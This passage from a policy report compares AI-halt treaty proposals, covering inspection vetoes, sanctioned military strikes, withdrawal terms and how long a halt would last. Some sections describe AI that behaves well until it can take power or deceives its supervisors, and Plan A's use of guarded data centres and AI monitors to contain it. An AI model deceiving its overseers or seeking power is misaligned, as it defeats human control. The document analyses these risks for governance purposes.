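| Finding of a violation, with extra monitoring, surrender of chips or a call for sanctions | None | The United States and China |
| Protective Actions, up to military strikes | None | Nobody's; the Council reviews them afterwards |

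### The inspection that one government can refuse

A challenge inspection needs consensus on the Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. If American intelligence reported a secret cluster in Sichuan, China could block the inspection by voting against it. The United States could do the same for a site in Nevada, and either could block an inspection of a friendly country. Short-notice inspections of the two states most able to build superintelligence would therefore require those states' permission.

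MIRI's earlier text, the September 2025 version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, let a majority of a 15-member council order an inspection anywhere. MIRI introduced the veto when it replaced that council with two governments.

By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues give as their model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council votes to stop it within 12 hours. That means 31 members would have to object, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The draft is stricter in one respect, since the convention lets a state delay full access for up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country, but a delay is a smaller problem than having no inspection at all.

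Even a strong right of inspection may go unused. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, although several accused others of cheating. Governments worry that inspectors will find nothing, or that the accused will demand an inspection in return.

As a fallback, the draft relies on national intelligence. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort, and the CTB would have to give both of them everything it received, unfiltered. Members would promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote surveillance, or to hide things from them, in wording MIRI borrowed from the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Article X also protects whistleblowers by cancelling any contract that would silence them, offering them and their families asylum and travel documents, and making retaliation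 itself a violation.

This is a real safeguard, but the record of intelligence is mixed. The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme after it joined the 1972 ban, and Western governments learned its scale only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. His case is a good argument for the asylum clause, but it also shows that satellites and spies can miss a programme with tens of thousands of employees for years. In 2003 American and British intelligence made the opposite mistake, judging that Iraq had stockpiles of banned weapons when it had none. Inspectors in either country could have settled the question more reliably than analysts abroad.

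If China refused an inspection, the United States could not check its suspicion. It would have to choose between living with the doubt, leaving the agreement, and using force based on its own intelligence, a choice that inspections are supposed to spare governments.

Some American analysts expect China to exploit any such weakness. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China favours arms control on AI because it intends to cheat, while American courts would hold the United States to its promises. They compare this to Germany's behaviour under the Treaty of Versailles. Their claim about China's intentions is hard to test, but the two legal systems do differ in this way, and an inspection that China can veto will not reassure people who expect it to cheat.

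Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight. It ranks these lowest, followed by agreements that only let members raise concerns, then those in which states report on themselves, with verified compliance higher up. MIRI's draft belongs near the top for routine checks at declared sites, but it offers little more than a chance to raise concerns about a suspected secret site in China or the United States.

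Negotiators could fix this without changing the Council. They could let an inspection proceed unless both members objected, or let each of the two powers carry out a fixed number of inspections a year without needing approval. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia 18 each, though only at sites on agreed lists. Governments would resist opening undeclared military sites to a rival, and would probably insist on being allowed to cover equipment unrelated to AI.

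### Protective Actions

If the Council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include cyberattacks on an AI project, seizure of its chips, and military strikes on its hardware or buildings. Because the Council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

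Under Article XII, any party with "credible evidence" of activity aimed at building ASI can take Protective Actions against a member or non-member without the Council's recommendation. The party itself judges the evidence. The September text in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies treats all unauthorised development beyond its training limits as an attempt to build ASI, so a company's secret training of a medium-sized language model could in principle lead to an airstrike on its host country.

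Scher and colleagues attach conditions to this power. Outside emergencies, a state must first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the state must limit harm to civilians where it can. It may not use the action to seize territory or resources or to change a government. As soon as security permits, it must publicly explain what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended.

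The Council reviews each action afterwards and can punish one that was unnecessary or badly aimed. But the United States or China could veto a finding that its own strike was unlawful, so only smaller countries would face a review they could not block.

Other members also promise not to retaliate against a measured action or treat it as aggression. This promise could conflict with their alliances. If China struck a data centre in Japan and called the strike a Protective Action, the United States would have to decide whether it was "measured" before knowing whether its defence treaty with Japan applied. China and the United States could easily disagree about whether the strike was measured while both had forces on alert.

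The idea goes back to Yudkowsky's 2023 essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which urged governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and to fear a war between nations less than a breach of the moratorium. Article XII is much more restrained. In a 2026 essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky accepts that all law ultimately rests on force. He wants states to use force through law, and opposes private attacks on AI researchers.

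Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could restrain AI development without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They expect states to hold back from building superintelligence alone because rivals would disable the project. They say they are describing how major powers may soon behave, not calling for attacks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that big state-backed projects may learn to resist cyberattacks. Rivals could then threaten them only with missiles, which would make every crisis more dangerous.

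In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher doubt that states should rely on threats of sabotage to restrain each other. They think such a standoff would probably be safer than an arms race but could still end with somebody building an AI that nobody controls. Provided its inspections work, a treaty should make the standoff more stable, because states would know in advance which activities might provoke an attack and would have other ways to resolve suspicions about each other.

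### Does the UN Charter allow it?

Article XII bases its permission to use force on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence. The Charter forbids states to use force against each other. *Predictive defense systems and pre-emptive strikes under international law*, a guide by the law firm ARROWS, gives only two exceptions: force that the Security Council authorises, and self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A strike before any attack is lawful only if the threat is imminent and the force is necessary and proportionate.

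Lawyers disagree about how early a state can act in self-defence. On the strictest reading, the attack must already have started. Many lawyers also accept a strike against an attack that is about to happen. They trace this rule to 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamer that supplied rebels in Canada. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain must show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming" and left no time to deliberate. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed a looser standard that also takes into account how much damage the attack would do and whether there would be a later chance to prevent it.

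Bethlehem's standard gives MIRI its best argument, because human extinction is the largest possible harm and a state that waited until ASI existed might have no chance to act. But Bethlehem wrote the standard for cases where somebody is preparing an armed attack, and had terrorist groups in mind. A company that trains a model to sell it is not attacking anyone, even if the model might accidentally kill everyone. A government would also struggle to show that the danger was imminent, because nobody knows how far any given project is from ASI.

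The Security Council rejected a stronger claim in 1981, after Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor that it believed would produce material for nuclear weapons, and said it was defending itself. Every member of the Council, including the United States, voted to condemn the attack. In 2004 an expert panel advising the UN Secretary-General accepted self-defence against imminent attacks but said that a state facing a more distant threat should take its evidence to the Security Council.

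Necessity may be a closer legal fit. It sometimes excuses a state that breaks a rule to escape a grave and imminent peril. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a wrecked Liberian tanker in international waters, to burn off its oil before it reached the coast. Nobody had attacked Britain, and no government protested. But the UN's legal experts do not accept necessity as an excuse for aggression against another state, and bombing a data centre on foreign soil would be very different from bombing an abandoned ship in international waters.

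The draft has a stronger legal basis for using force against its own members than against other states, because a state can consent to foreign force on its territory. The African Union's founding treaty lets it intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. Lawyers still disagree about whether such advance consent holds if the government objects when the troops arrive. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's duties under the Charter also override its duties under other treaties.

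None of this helps against states outside the treaty, because under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent. Parties to MIRI's proposed treaty could promise each other not to retaliate for a strike on a non-party, but the non-party and its allies would have made no such promise. They could call the strike aggression and claim self-defence under the same Article 51 of the UN Charter.

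The Security Council offers a better route because it can authorise force and bind every UN member. In 2004, for example, it ordered all states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of terrorists. The United States and China hold two of its five permanent seats. If they agreed on a halt, they would then need enough votes from the elected members and no veto from Britain, France or Russia. A resolution could require states that never signed the treaty to obey its basic prohibition. Scher and colleagues could give the Security Council a much larger role than they do. Under their draft, a state could appeal to it before using force, and the Executive Council could refer recommendations on violations to it.

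### What force achieved in Iraq and Iran

Scher and colleagues say that precedents show what governments are willing to do but do not prove that it works, and their examples support this caution.

Around 2010, the United States and Israel reportedly used computer code called Stuxnet to destroy Iranian centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It broke roughly a thousand of them without killing anyone. Iran replaced them and went on to enrich far more uranium. Neither the United States nor Israel has officially admitted responsibility, whereas Article XII would require a public statement. The target would learn from the statement how to end the attack, but its government would find it harder to back down quietly.

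UN inspectors destroyed most of Iraq's banned weapons and equipment after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq obstructed them, and in December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed it for four days. The inspectors had left just before the bombing and did not return for almost four years. During that gap, foreign governments had little reliable information, and their mistaken belief that Iraq was rearming became the main public argument for the 2003 invasion.

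Iran shows how slowly the gentler steps can work. Its secret nuclear programme came to light in 2002, and the agreement to limit it followed in 2015, according to the case studies in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). The United States left that agreement in 2018. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and American aircraft joined nine days later. Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA within weeks, and inspectors lost track of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

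The United States and Israel followed the limited strikes with a broader attack on Iran on 28 February 2026, two days after talks at which Iran and the United States had agreed to keep negotiating, according to the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*. The attack killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and a strike on a girls' school reportedly killed nearly a hundred children. The article describes the operation as the worst case so far in a deliberate pattern of breaking international law. Kushwaha and Jaiswal (2026), in *Anticipatory Military Action on Nuclear Facilities and the Transformation of Article 51*, also see a crisis in the law of anticipatory self-defence.

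Article XII would forbid an attack on a country's leadership, but it dates from before the 2026 war, when the June strikes could still be seen as a narrow operation. In both Iraq and Iran, bombing left the outside world knowing less about each country's weapons programme than before. Such a loss of knowledge would be especially harmful under a halt treaty, which depends on knowing where the chips are.

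A strike on AI hardware might do more lasting damage than one on centrifuges. Iran could build its own centrifuges, but very few countries can make advanced AI chips. A coalition that controlled the supply could stop the target from replacing the chips it lost. However, engineers can copy a trained model to another country in hours, so a strike would have to come before training finished.

Every country attacked in these examples lacked nuclear weapons and was much weaker than its attackers. The examples don't show how a violation by the United States or China could be handled, because neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war. Article XII is a realistic threat mainly against countries that could not strike back.

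### Countries that stay out

MIRI argues that a halt treaty can succeed without every country if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and the cloud services that give remote access to them. If the United States, China and their close allies joined, almost nobody outside the coalition could make state-of-the-art AI hardware. Outsiders' existing chips would wear out or become obsolete, and monitoring inside the coalition would stop outsiders from renting replacements over the internet.

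MIRI acknowledges that outsiders could still cause trouble. They could hire the coalition's unemployed researchers, host secret projects for its members, or invent methods that need fewer chips. Their companies could undercut firms that had to pay for compliance, and those firms would lobby against joining. A member that saw an outsider close to building superintelligence, and doubted that anyone could stop it, might abandon the halt and start racing too.

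The plan would reward members with access to the coalition's computers for approved uses and give poorer members technical help. Outsiders would lose access to chips and chipmaking equipment, and coalition countries might ban imports of their AI services. Members could not fund, teach or supply forbidden research anywhere, and a researcher who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. Former AI developers would be offered paid work on safer subjects, which would make them more expensive to recruit.

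Unlike sabotage, most of these penalties are lawful, because a state may generally choose what it sells and to whom. They also have good precedents in two earlier treaties. Since 2000 the Chemical Weapons Convention has barred its members from trading certain chemicals with non-members, and the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined. These restrictions gave manufacturers a reason to want their governments to join.

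The argument is much weaker if a country with many chips stays out. An outsider that owned 100,000 H100s on the treaty's first day could match Grok 4's training in two months, long before its hardware wore out. MIRI accepts this and calls it vital that countries with very large numbers of chips join. The coalition therefore needs all the main chip owners and chipmakers, but it can work without other countries.

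It also assumes that outsiders could not make up for a lack of chips with better methods. MIRI thinks a poorly equipped state would need many years to do so. That estimate looks less reliable now that AI systems can do some research more efficiently than human experts.

Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects more broadly to partial coalitions, arguing that verification has to reach wherever the risks are, including countries that the members distrust, and that states are more likely to obey rules they helped to write. MIRI's coalition mostly meets the verification requirement because China would be a founding member. It does poorly on legitimacy because other states would have no vote on the Council.

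In a proposal that eva b posted on LessWrong, middle powers would form their own coalition and use trade restrictions to push other countries, including the superpowers, into a verification system like MIRI's. Members would control exports of AI hardware and software and refuse AI services from non-members. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan together hold much of the chip supply chain. But each relies on the United States for defence or trade, and Washington could put heavy pressure on any government that tried to cut off American companies.

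### Leaving

Article XV lets a state withdraw if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The state judges this for itself, as in most arms control treaties, and must give 12 months' notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days.

During those months, the departing state must hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to Council-approved custodians, or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues found no such conditions in earlier treaties. Once outside the treaty, the state cannot buy more of these chips or equipment, and other states may still take Protective Actions if it works towards ASI.

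The terms would make leaving almost pointless for a small country, as intended, but they might also discourage it from joining. South Korea, for instance, would have to accept that a future government could leave only by surrendering the equipment used by one of the country's largest industries.

The clause would be nearly impossible to enforce against a superpower. American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and a president who wanted to resume the race would not ship those chips abroad first. The United States would also keep its Council seat throughout the notice period, and with it a veto over the choice of custodians. A government that stopped cooperating could train a very large model long before the 12 months were over.

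North Korea is the precedent that worries MIRI most. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions even though North Korea had left the treaty, which supports the idea that a state can still face obligations after it withdraws. But the sanctions did not make it disarm. The 21 years between joining and testing could still count as a partial success, since a halt treaty is also meant to gain time.

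An agreement may collapse when a powerful state leaves. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that after the United States abandoned the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, governments tried for more than five years to restore it fully and failed. The United States also left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, and Russia later ended its self-imposed limits on those missiles. If either Council member left a halt treaty, the other would have little reason to stay.

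Scher and colleagues suggest stronger barriers to withdrawal that they left out of their draft treaty. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Or members could put their main data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner withdrew. These measures would penalise withdrawal much more heavily without the use of bombing. However, hospitals, banks and armed forces increasingly run on the same chips, and few governments would give a rival the power to turn them off.

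### Penalties in the other two plans

PauseAI's 2024 outline has no penalties for states, no provision for force and no exit clause. PauseAI wanted every state to join at the time, which would leave no outsiders but would not stop members from cheating. Miller later suggested that PauseAI's agency could enforce the treaty with a superhuman AI once one was safe, but this does not cover enforcement before such a system exists.

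ControlAI goes a little further. Miotti wants states to sanction those that break the rules of *A Narrow Path*, but the plan's provisions on force and withdrawal are unconfirmed. His 2023 draft treaty leaves violations to the Security Council and puts no conditions on a departing state's chips. Enforcement matters most for governments that think the danger is exaggerated, because a government that accepted Miotti's more recent argument, that no country gains from building such dangerous AI, would have little wish to cheat.

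A plan that does not mention airstrikes is easier to present to a parliament, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an agreement could leave the use of force implicit, as similar agreements often do. They made it explicit because they think deterrence is essential and because written conditions might prevent abuse. The second reason is stronger. A treaty cannot give its members a right to bomb outsiders, and powerful states have used force without such a right, but a treaty can commit its members to trying sanctions first, explaining their actions publicly and stopping when the danger has passed. MIRI could keep those commitments in its draft and drop the claim about Article 51.

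## How long would the halt last, and would a milder agreement do?

None of the three plans sets a date for the halt to end. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* aims for its first-phase laws to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, but this is a target, not an expiry date. MIRI's draft has unlimited duration, and PauseAI would wait until developers know how to make such systems safe. The length of the halt therefore depends on the conditions for resuming and on who decides whether they have been met.

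| Plan | Conditions for resuming | Who decides | Can anyone measure them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Developers can build the systems safely and keep them under democratic control | The AI Safety Agency, one system at a time | No agreed test for either |
| ControlAI | A science that predicts what an AI can do before anyone builds it; even then, only AI below superintelligence | Unconfirmed | Partly, by comparing predictions with results |
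| MIRI | Suggestions only, including years of success in alignment research and expert consensus | The United States and China, by consensus | Partly, but only on systems weaker than ASI |

MIRI gives the fullest list of conditions for ending the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until alignment research, which aims to get AI to pursue the goals people intend, is a strong field that has been solving problems for years. Experts would have to agree that its methods work for ASI. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to build ASI. They might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

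None of these conditions is in the draft's fifteen articles, so Washington and Beijing could legally resume development before the conditions are met or continue the halt afterward. They would have to amend the agreement to permit ASI itself, because Article I bans it. But the agreement's technical body can raise the limits on computing power without an amendment if neither government objects. The halt could therefore end in practice through a series of technical changes, years before anyone proposed lifting the ban.

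Researchers could measure some of the evidence by predicting how a new model will behave, publishing the predictions and counting how many came true. After several years, governments would have a record to examine. But the record would cover only systems weaker than superintelligence, and an AI able to take power might also be able to behave well until it had the chance. Whether PauseAI's condition of democratic control has been met is a political judgment, which laboratory tests cannot settle.

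### A ban with no agreed way out

If nobody can say what evidence would end the halt, people who want it to continue can always ask for more. MIRI's consensus rule makes this worse because either superpower could keep the limits in place by withholding consent, and the one behind in AI would have a reason to. PauseAI accepts that its halt might never end.

Scher and colleagues reply that experts disagree about how hard alignment is, so governments should prepare for a long halt, which leaders can shorten if they later decide that less time is enough. They concede that a five-year pause might be substantially less risky than the present race, but say it might also be too short. Even if researchers solved alignment quickly, leaders would probably want years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and concentrated power. They also think leaders may one day have to choose between letting a secret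 project build ASI first and ending the agreement to build it themselves.

The draft rightly omits a scientific test, since the science for one does not exist yet, but it could say more about procedure. It provides for a review conference every three years, but the conference cannot end the halt. The treaty could require the Council to publish, at each conference, what evidence it would accept for raising the limits and what is still missing. The treaty could also have a fixed term. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a 25-year term, which its members extended indefinitely in 1995. With a halt treaty, though, every government would know from the expiry date when to have its chips ready.

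### Stopping only when the danger is close

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, would let development continue for now. Its Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed in TIME in 2024, would commit at least the United States and China to halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. Public AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States, China and elsewhere would decide when AI had reached that point. In the fuller version by Scholefield and colleagues, developers above a compute threshold would face audits of their models, security and management, and an international network of institutes could order a pause.

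The attraction is that nobody gives up anything before there is evidence of danger. Existing models and narrow systems would be unaffected. The Observatory argues that developers may need a long time to find what AI still lacks to reach human level, and that a full pause would forgo a lot of good in the meantime. It still wants the treaty in place early, since after another breakthrough like the transformer, developers could reach human-level AI with only a few months of training.

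Under the conditional treaty, developers could keep building more general systems if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year (one in 50,000), which the Observatory gives as the accepted limit for nuclear reactors. Engineers can estimate this risk for a reactor because they know how often its pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable figures for AI. If the only evidence were trouble-free operation, it would take about 150,000 years to show with 95% confidence that a system met the limit. A regulator who applied the limit strictly would have to refuse every advanced model, which would turn the treaty into a full halt, while one who relied on expert opinion could approve almost anything.

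The limit also seems to apply to each model separately. If a hundred models each carried the maximum risk of 0.002% a year, and their risks were independent, the combined risk would be about 0.2% a year, or 4% over twenty years, which few governments would knowingly accept.

The institutes that would act as judges are public bodies, which makes them independent of the companies but answerable to governments that may be racing each other. The proposal in TIME has no rule for cases where the American institute sees a danger and the Chinese one does not.

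MIRI argues against waiting because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so the warning may come too late. Governments would then have to control how people run the model, which takes more intrusive monitoring than limiting training. Delay also gives chips time to spread and governments time to build secret data centres. The growth in chip stocks and automated research since 2025 supports the general case against waiting. A conditional treaty could avoid part of this difficulty by counting chips from the first day, even while training continued.

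### Higher caps

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, would limit computation from the start but at a much higher level. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes capping the computation that goes into any AI model's output at 10²⁷ FLOP and the speed of any system at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The first cap is a thousand times MIRI's limit on training and twice the estimated figure for Grok 4. The second is about the top speed of 100,000 H100 chips. Developers would have to report their computation once they passed a hundredth of either cap.

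Much of the enforcement would rely on controls built into the chips, like those PauseAI and MIRI hope for. Aguirre says today's chips already have the features needed for a first version, and that checking compliance would need the cooperation of only a handful of large companies.

Liability would discourage dangerous projects below the caps. Developers of systems with high capability, generality and autonomy would be liable for harm even if they had not been careless, and some executives could face criminal charges. A developer could avoid this strict liability by showing that its system lacked one of the three properties or was safe. Regulators would later add licences, with requirements rising from notification to numerical guarantees of safety before development began.

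Aguirre's plan would not restrict universities or most companies, and its main provisions do not include a general ban on research. It also limits how fast AI can run, which MIRI's training limits do not. This is an advantage now that models give better answers when they reason for longer.

Aguirre's higher cap leaves a thinner safety margin than MIRI's. If training methods improve threefold a year, as MIRI assumes, a developer at MIRI's cap would need a little over six years to make up the thousandfold difference and reach roughly where a developer at Aguirre's cap would start. Aguirre accepts that his caps would become harder to maintain as hardware got cheaper, and might have to fall as methods improved. If training runs have kept growing at their earlier rate, the largest of late 2026 used about four times his limit, so his caps may no longer be mild.

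Like MIRI, he leaves the end of the halt open. People might eventually choose to build controllable human-level AI, or even to let machines run the world, but only with a deep scientific understanding of AI and after a worldwide discussion.

### Superintelligence in 2040

Unlike the other two, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) gives the halt's opponents a year-by-year account of what to do with the extra time. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. They expect superintelligence in about 2030 if nobody intervenes. They recommend Plan A, in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they believe people can slow superintelligence but not prevent it.

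Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, explains how it would work in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments first take joint control of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides can audit. From the early 2030s they raise a shared limit on AI capability, stopping in the mid-2030s when AI is about as able as the best human experts. Vast numbers of these systems then work on alignment, medicine and other problems. Around 2040, if everyone is very confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while people keep control of ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows, although Alexander would wait until 2100 if the AIs advised it.

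Plan A takes the opposite approach to research from MIRI's draft. Frontier training centres would publish their designs, training methods and alignment techniques, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. Publication should speed up safety research, expose dangerous practices, and let dozens of companies catch up so that none gains overwhelming power. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the chips the other had acquired since signing, for instance with remote switches. Plan A depends on such switches, which MIRI mentions as an optional barrier to withdrawal.

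Alexander's main argument against a longer halt is that agreements break down over time. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, was suspended by Russia in 2023 and expired in 2026. A deal that produced nothing for fifty years would probably collapse too, and the race to build superintelligence would resume. Cheaper chips and better methods would also make cheating easier every year, and other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, would continue during the halt.

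Hidden chips also limit how long the halt could last. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a state using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The limit depends heavily on that second estimate. About 300,000 H100s would make up 1.5% of today's world stock, enough to repeat Grok 4's training in under three weeks. Under Plan A, the people running those chips could also read everyone else's methods.

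Nate Soares, MIRI's president, calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, but doubts it would work as written. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his reasons in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026). Soares thinks people working with AIs on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks the correct answer may be that nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like present methods, and he expects people to continue anyway. He does not consider Plan A certain to end in disaster, because it could still produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut everything down.

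Plan A is hardly a milder agreement. It needs nearly the same chip register, factory controls and foreign auditors as MIRI's draft. It would also confine AI-driven industry to monitored zones, because if two economies started equal and one grew by 150% a year while the other grew by 100%, the first would be nine times the size of the second after a decade. Two governments that could enforce all this could probably enforce a halt. The plans differ over what governments should do once they control the chips, and the right choice depends mostly on whether AI can help to solve alignment.

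### Could AI do the alignment research?

If AI can solve the alignment problem, a short pause might be enough. OpenAI once had a team with this goal, and it is a main interest of one of Anthropic's research groups. Scher and colleagues concede that such a plan might work for a developer far more cautious than any today, but call it an irresponsible gamble. AI at roughly human level might not solve the problem quickly, and a more capable AI that could solve it would be more dangerous to create. People would also need either an AI they could already trust or a way to get useful work out of one they couldn't.

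Plan A relies on the last of these. Its AIs would work in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch everything they did and report anything suspicious to people. Alexander does not expect these measures to contain a superintelligence, so the plan stops below that level.

Evidence from late 2026 partly supports each side. In TasteVal, AI chose experiments more efficiently than human experts, and one of the problems, making a model resist malicious prompts, was a real safety task. Developers can evidently get useful research from AI that is not fully reliable. This weakens MIRI's doubt that early systems could be made to help, although those systems would be more capable than today's and better at deceiving their supervisors.

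But in the same study, hiding the scoring method made an earlier model much less efficient, and the hardest part of alignment has no score. People can't use trial and error to check whether a method keeps superintelligence under control, because they might not get another try after a failure. Automated research looks likely to speed up work whose results people can check, which doesn't include the part of alignment that worries MIRI.

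Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, takes a position between the two. In an interview summarised by Reed (2026), he says that the companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. He wants governments to slow the race now.

Automated alignment research would still be possible during a halt, because MIRI's draft leaves existing models in use. A treaty could reserve monitored data centres for alignment work with current models, and inspectors could check that nobody used the centres to improve AI in general. That rule would be hard to enforce, since methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably often make it more useful too. Even so, governments could learn how much current models help with alignment research before allowing more capable ones.

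### Building defences instead

Another alternative is to let AI advance while strengthening society against it, such as with better vaccines and more secure software. Scher and colleagues approve of such work but consider it insufficient. They argue that some weapons, possibly including biological ones, are much cheaper to use than to defend against. Even where defence wins in the end, attackers may have the advantage for a while. For example, programmers might eventually secure every power station and hospital, but AI that could attack those facilities would probably arrive first. ASI might also create entirely new dangers, such as advanced nanotechnology or new ways of manipulating people.

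The point about timing is persuasive, but it also supports doing both, because defenders benefit from every extra year. MIRI itself lists strengthening critical infrastructure as one use of the time its agreement would provide. MIRI also thinks it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology would be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against. That claim is more speculative, because nobody can check a forecast about inventions that do not exist.

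### What a halt would cost

The biggest drawback of a halt may be losing the good that more capable AI would have done. Alexander thinks blocking technology has historically been one of the worst bets a society can make, because it leads to avoidable poverty and death. He expects Plan A to bring cures for cancer by 2035, and under the plan each citizen would receive a yearly dividend of $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million by 2035. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group are "not exactly de-growthers". Mowshowitz finds the plan's economic projections too optimistic, though not crazy.

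A rough calculation shows that the case for a halt depends on how much it would reduce the chance of extinction. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so if a halt delayed a cure by five years, 50 million more people would die, or about 0.6% of everyone now alive. Counting only those now alive, the delay would be justified if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.6 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 10% should readily accept the delay, provided the halt removed a reasonable share of the risk, but someone who puts it at one in a thousand should refuse. The delay would cause fewer deaths if medical AI, which all three plans treat more leniently, could find the cure without general systems.

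Investors would lose a great deal at once. NVIDIA alone reached a market value of $5 trillion in October 2025 because investors expected years of rising sales, but MIRI's draft would let the Council limit production to replacing old chips. Pension funds hold many of these shares. The rest of the economy would lose future improvements more than present output, because existing AI services would continue where inspectors could monitor them.

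A halt could also be dangerous when it ended. If chips accumulated or training methods kept improving, developers could make years of progress in a few months once the limits were lifted, leaving little time to notice problems. The risk is greatest under ControlAI's plan, which bans kinds of AI system but lets most research continue. If methods improved threefold each year for ten years, the same chips would be about 59,000 times as effective, although progress would probably slow if nobody could test ideas at full scale. MIRI's research ban and production cap would reduce the backlog, which is one of the better arguments for these two unpopular measures. Plan A would use up the backlog gradually, but its enormous stock of new chips could make a rush possible if the deal failed and the switches did not work.

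Lifting the halt in stages would reduce this danger under any of the plans. For example, MIRI's technical body could triple the training limit each year and test the resulting models before the next increase. A limit that started at 10²⁴ FLOP would take six years to pass the compute used to train Grok 4.

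## How do the groups expect to get a treaty signed, and how far have they come?

MIRI expects a treaty to grow out of small agreements between the United States and China. ControlAI tries to persuade legislators one by one to demand a ban, and PauseAI wants voters to pressure them. By December 2026, ControlAI had made the most visible progress. It had the support of more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers, and its own bill was before the British Parliament. But most of the lawmakers endorsed binding rules or a general ban, not a detailed draft plan. No government appears to have adopted the compute limits, inspections or institutions proposed in any of the plans.

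### MIRI's six stages

Scher and colleagues describe one way today's politics could lead to their proposed agreement. They call it a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, because nobody can predict how the negotiations would go.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration. They promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections, and begin tracking chips |
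| 2 | Senior officials get secure lines to each other. The two countries exchange yearly confidential reports on their most important AI systems and data centres, and give notice of large training runs |
| 3 | They negotiate the ban and test ways of checking how chips are used |
| 4 | The full agreement takes effect |
| 5 | Researchers work on alignment, while governments prepare for unemployment, misuse and concentrated power |
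| 6 | The world builds superintelligence safely |

The early stages require little of either side. The yearly reports would leave out model weights and algorithms, and other countries could later join using the same forms. The drawback is that the wait could be long, since nothing limits training until stage 4 and Scher and colleagues put no dates on the stages. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and signed their first limits on long-range nuclear missiles in 1972. If AI talks also took nine years, and training methods became three times as efficient each year, as MIRI assumes, training a given model would by then take almost 20,000 times less computation.

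The groups also list steps that governments could take now. The United States and China could set up AI hotlines and agree on standards for testing whether models help people make biological weapons. Countries with large AI industries could tell each other where their big data centres are and refrain from building secret ones. Governments could start tracking chips, pay for research on chips that report their own use, and run trial inspections using satellite images.

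A government could justify most of the steps on MIRI's list on ordinary security grounds, whatever its view of superintelligence. The US has already done something close to one of them, which is to set up a standing team to assess new models. After Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, the Trump administration ordered voluntary reviews of models before release, according to Miotti. The order was a response to cyberattacks, and nothing suggests that it came from MIRI's list.

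### From voters to legislators

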